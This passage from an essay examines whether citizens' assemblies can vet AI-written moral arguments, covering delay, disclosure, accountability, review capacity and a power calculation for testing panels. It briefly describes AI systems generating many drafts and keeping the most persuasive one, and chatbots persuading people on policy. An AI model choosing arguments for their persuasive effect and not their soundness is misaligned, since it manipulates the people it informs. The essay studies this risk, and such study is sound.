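Allowing time before a vote is still useful when AI supplies the arguments, because first impressions fade and checkers have a chance to work. How useful it is depends on what members do in that time. In the seven weeks between hearing an argument and voting on it, they could reflect calmly or keep asking the same chatbot for reassurance. And if sound arguments lose their force as fast as unsound ones, delay makes members harder to persuade without improving their judgment.

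The secret ballot protects members from the disapproval of others at their table equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the argument. It does not help when a member sincerely believes a false claim. Organisers could add an earlier secret ballot, straight after members read an argument, to separate the argument's effect from that of the discussion.

An assembly mostly can't use credentials to judge arguments from AI as it can with human experts. Laffoy could find out where a doctor had trained and who employed her, which helped members judge how far to trust her on medicine. A chatbot writes with the same assurance about law, medicine and ethics, whether or not it is right. It is more useful to know which system people used, what they told it to do, and how many drafts they discarded. The number of drafts matters because, as *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out, an AI system can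 produce many possible answers and use the most persuasive one. An argument that somebody picked from 500 for its effect on test readers is weaker evidence than the same argument from a person who simply believed it.

Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them seems to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants read a card that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive intent and practices, and others read the same card without that information. Those who read the disclosure moved 6.83 points less, and the estimated effect ran in the same direction on all 60 policy issues. Labeling a message as AI-generated may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels did not make messages less persuasive. But a warning that reduces persuasion in general will also make sound arguments less persuasive, and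 the 2026 study did not measure whether participants resisted the right arguments.

Accountability is the last safeguard, and AI weakens it badly. A barrister who misled the Assembly would have risked her reputation, and an advocacy group could have lost its place in the programme, but an AI system faces no such risk. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) warns of persuasive text with no accountable source and asks for outputs that readers can trace to the original material. An organiser could go further and accept only arguments that a named person or organisation is willing to sign. The signatory would then answer for any errors, whoever or whatever wrote the argument. This would work for submissions and witnesses but not for private chatbot use, because nobody at the hearing would be responsible for what a member had read at home.

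### How many arguments an assembly could review

A chatbot can write a new moral argument in less than a minute, much faster than an assembly can review one. The Irish Assembly spent nine and a half days on abortion, spread over five weekends. At that pace, an assembly that met every second weekend could finish about five subjects a year. Smaller bodies could work faster, as the English jury on assisted dying took 24 hours of meetings.

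Checking is also slow. If an AI-supplied case contained 37 factual claims, the average per conversation in the 2026 experiments, and a researcher spent ten minutes on each, checking the facts alone would take about six hours. By comparison, the Assembly's members had 170 minutes to question all 17 advocacy groups.

An assembly could save most of this time by reviewing proposed changes instead of individual arguments. A thousand arguments for permitting assisted dying all support the same change, so members need to hear only the best few. Whoever chooses those few could steer the result. Dahl suggested having a second randomly selected body set the agenda, which would spread this power, but that body would also need briefing.

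The organisers would also need a rule for reopening a question. If any new argument were enough, a determined campaign could generate one every week until a panel said yes. With a 5% chance of a wrong approval each time, 14 separate reviews would give the campaign a better than even chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^14 is about 51%). But a ban on reopening would exclude sound objections that arrived late. Allowing a question to be reopened only at fixed intervals of a few years, with an exception for new facts, would be a reasonable compromise, though a brilliant new moral argument would have to wait as long as a bad one.

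An assembly could therefore act as a check on only a handful of large moral changes, and could not supervise the everyday moral advice that chatbots give to millions of people.

### What nobody has tried yet

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a mini-public to judge moral arguments written by AI. Researchers have mostly used AI to help members talk to each other. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented the best-known example, a system that helps people with diverse viewpoints find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether such systems could make it easier to combine broad participation with careful discussion. These systems work with opinions that participants already hold, whereas an assembly reviewing AI arguments would have to decide whether to accept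 arguments from outside.

Other recent projects also did not ask participants to review arguments supplied by AI. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, from Demos, describes a trial in the London borough of Camden in which 41 randomly selected residents discussed adult social care over three online sessions. The trial uses technology to bring many more people into the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the researchers instructed the AI not to argue for or against the policy and not to praise or criticise anyone's position. Those are sensible rules for a facilitator, but they exclude the situation a reviewing assembly would face, in which the AI argues for a position.

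### An illustrative test

As an illustration, an organiser could recruit panels matched by age, education and initial opinions, and give them all the same moral question and basic facts. One set of panels would hear a case written by people. Another would also hear an AI-supplied argument for a change, and a third would hear opposed arguments from different AI systems.

Some of the arguments are deliberately defective. One might contain a false statistic, another use "dignity" in two different senses, and another leave out the best-known objection. Before the test, supporters and opponents of the change agree on what the defects are. This avoids part of the difficulty of judging moral competence, because the organiser can know that an argument for assisted dying misstates a survey without knowing whether assisted dying is right.

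Members would privately record their opinions before reading, after reading, after discussion and some months later. The main comparison would be between how much the sound and defective versions changed their opinions. If both versions moved them equally, the panel's approval would be worthless as a check. If neither moved them, they would be showing learned helplessness, which is safe but also blocks good arguments. There would be evidence that discussion helps people tell the two apart only if the sound version moved them more. The organiser would have to reveal the planted errors at the end, and should keep the exercise separate from any vote that affects the law.

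The test would need many more people than it first appears. Suppose there is one panel of 99 for each condition, about half of the members in each favour the change, and each member's vote is independent. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be at least about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/99),

which is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Between February and April 2017, the share of the Assembly that wanted change rose by 24 points, in response to everything that happened over three weekends. Two panels of Ireland's size could therefore reliably detect only an effect almost as large as that. An argument that moved ten members out of 99 could decide a close vote, and the test would probably miss it.

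Discussion among members makes differences even harder to detect, because their answers are no longer independent. If ρ is the correlation between the votes of two members of the same panel, a panel of 99 provides only as much information as 99/(1 + 98ρ) independent people. If ρ is 0.01, that is 50 people, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 28 points. If ρ is 0.05, it is only 17 people, and the difference would have to exceed 40 points. With one panel per condition, the organiser couldn't estimate ρ or tell an effect of the AI from the influence of one persuasive member.

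Asking members for a rating on a scale instead of a yes or no would help somewhat. Two panels of 99 could then detect a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations, as long as members answered before they talked to each other. Lyu and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of 0.45 with 124 participants, but that figure is for a one-sided test. With the usual two-sided test, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.50. The moral shifts they found two weeks later were larger than this, so a reviewing panel could detect effects of that size in its members' private first reactions. It would have much more trouble detecting how discussion then changed those reactions.

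Many small panels would be better than a few large ones. To detect a difference of ten points, each condition needs the equivalent of about 392 independent people. With juries of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, that means about 860 members, or 35 juries, per condition, and over 100 juries for all three. Separate juries for the sound and defective versions would double the total. The organiser could use fewer juries by having each one judge several arguments on different questions, some sound and some defective, since comparisons within a jury cancel out whatever is peculiar to it. However, a jury that caught one planted error would probably become suspicious of the other arguments.

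Holding a hundred juries for five weekends each would be too expensive, but holding them online for a day or two would not. The deliberative poll run with Meta in 2022 had more than 6,000 people in its discussion groups alone. An organiser could afford to test either many short discussions or a few long ones, but the evidence from Ireland for trusting assemblies comes from long ones.
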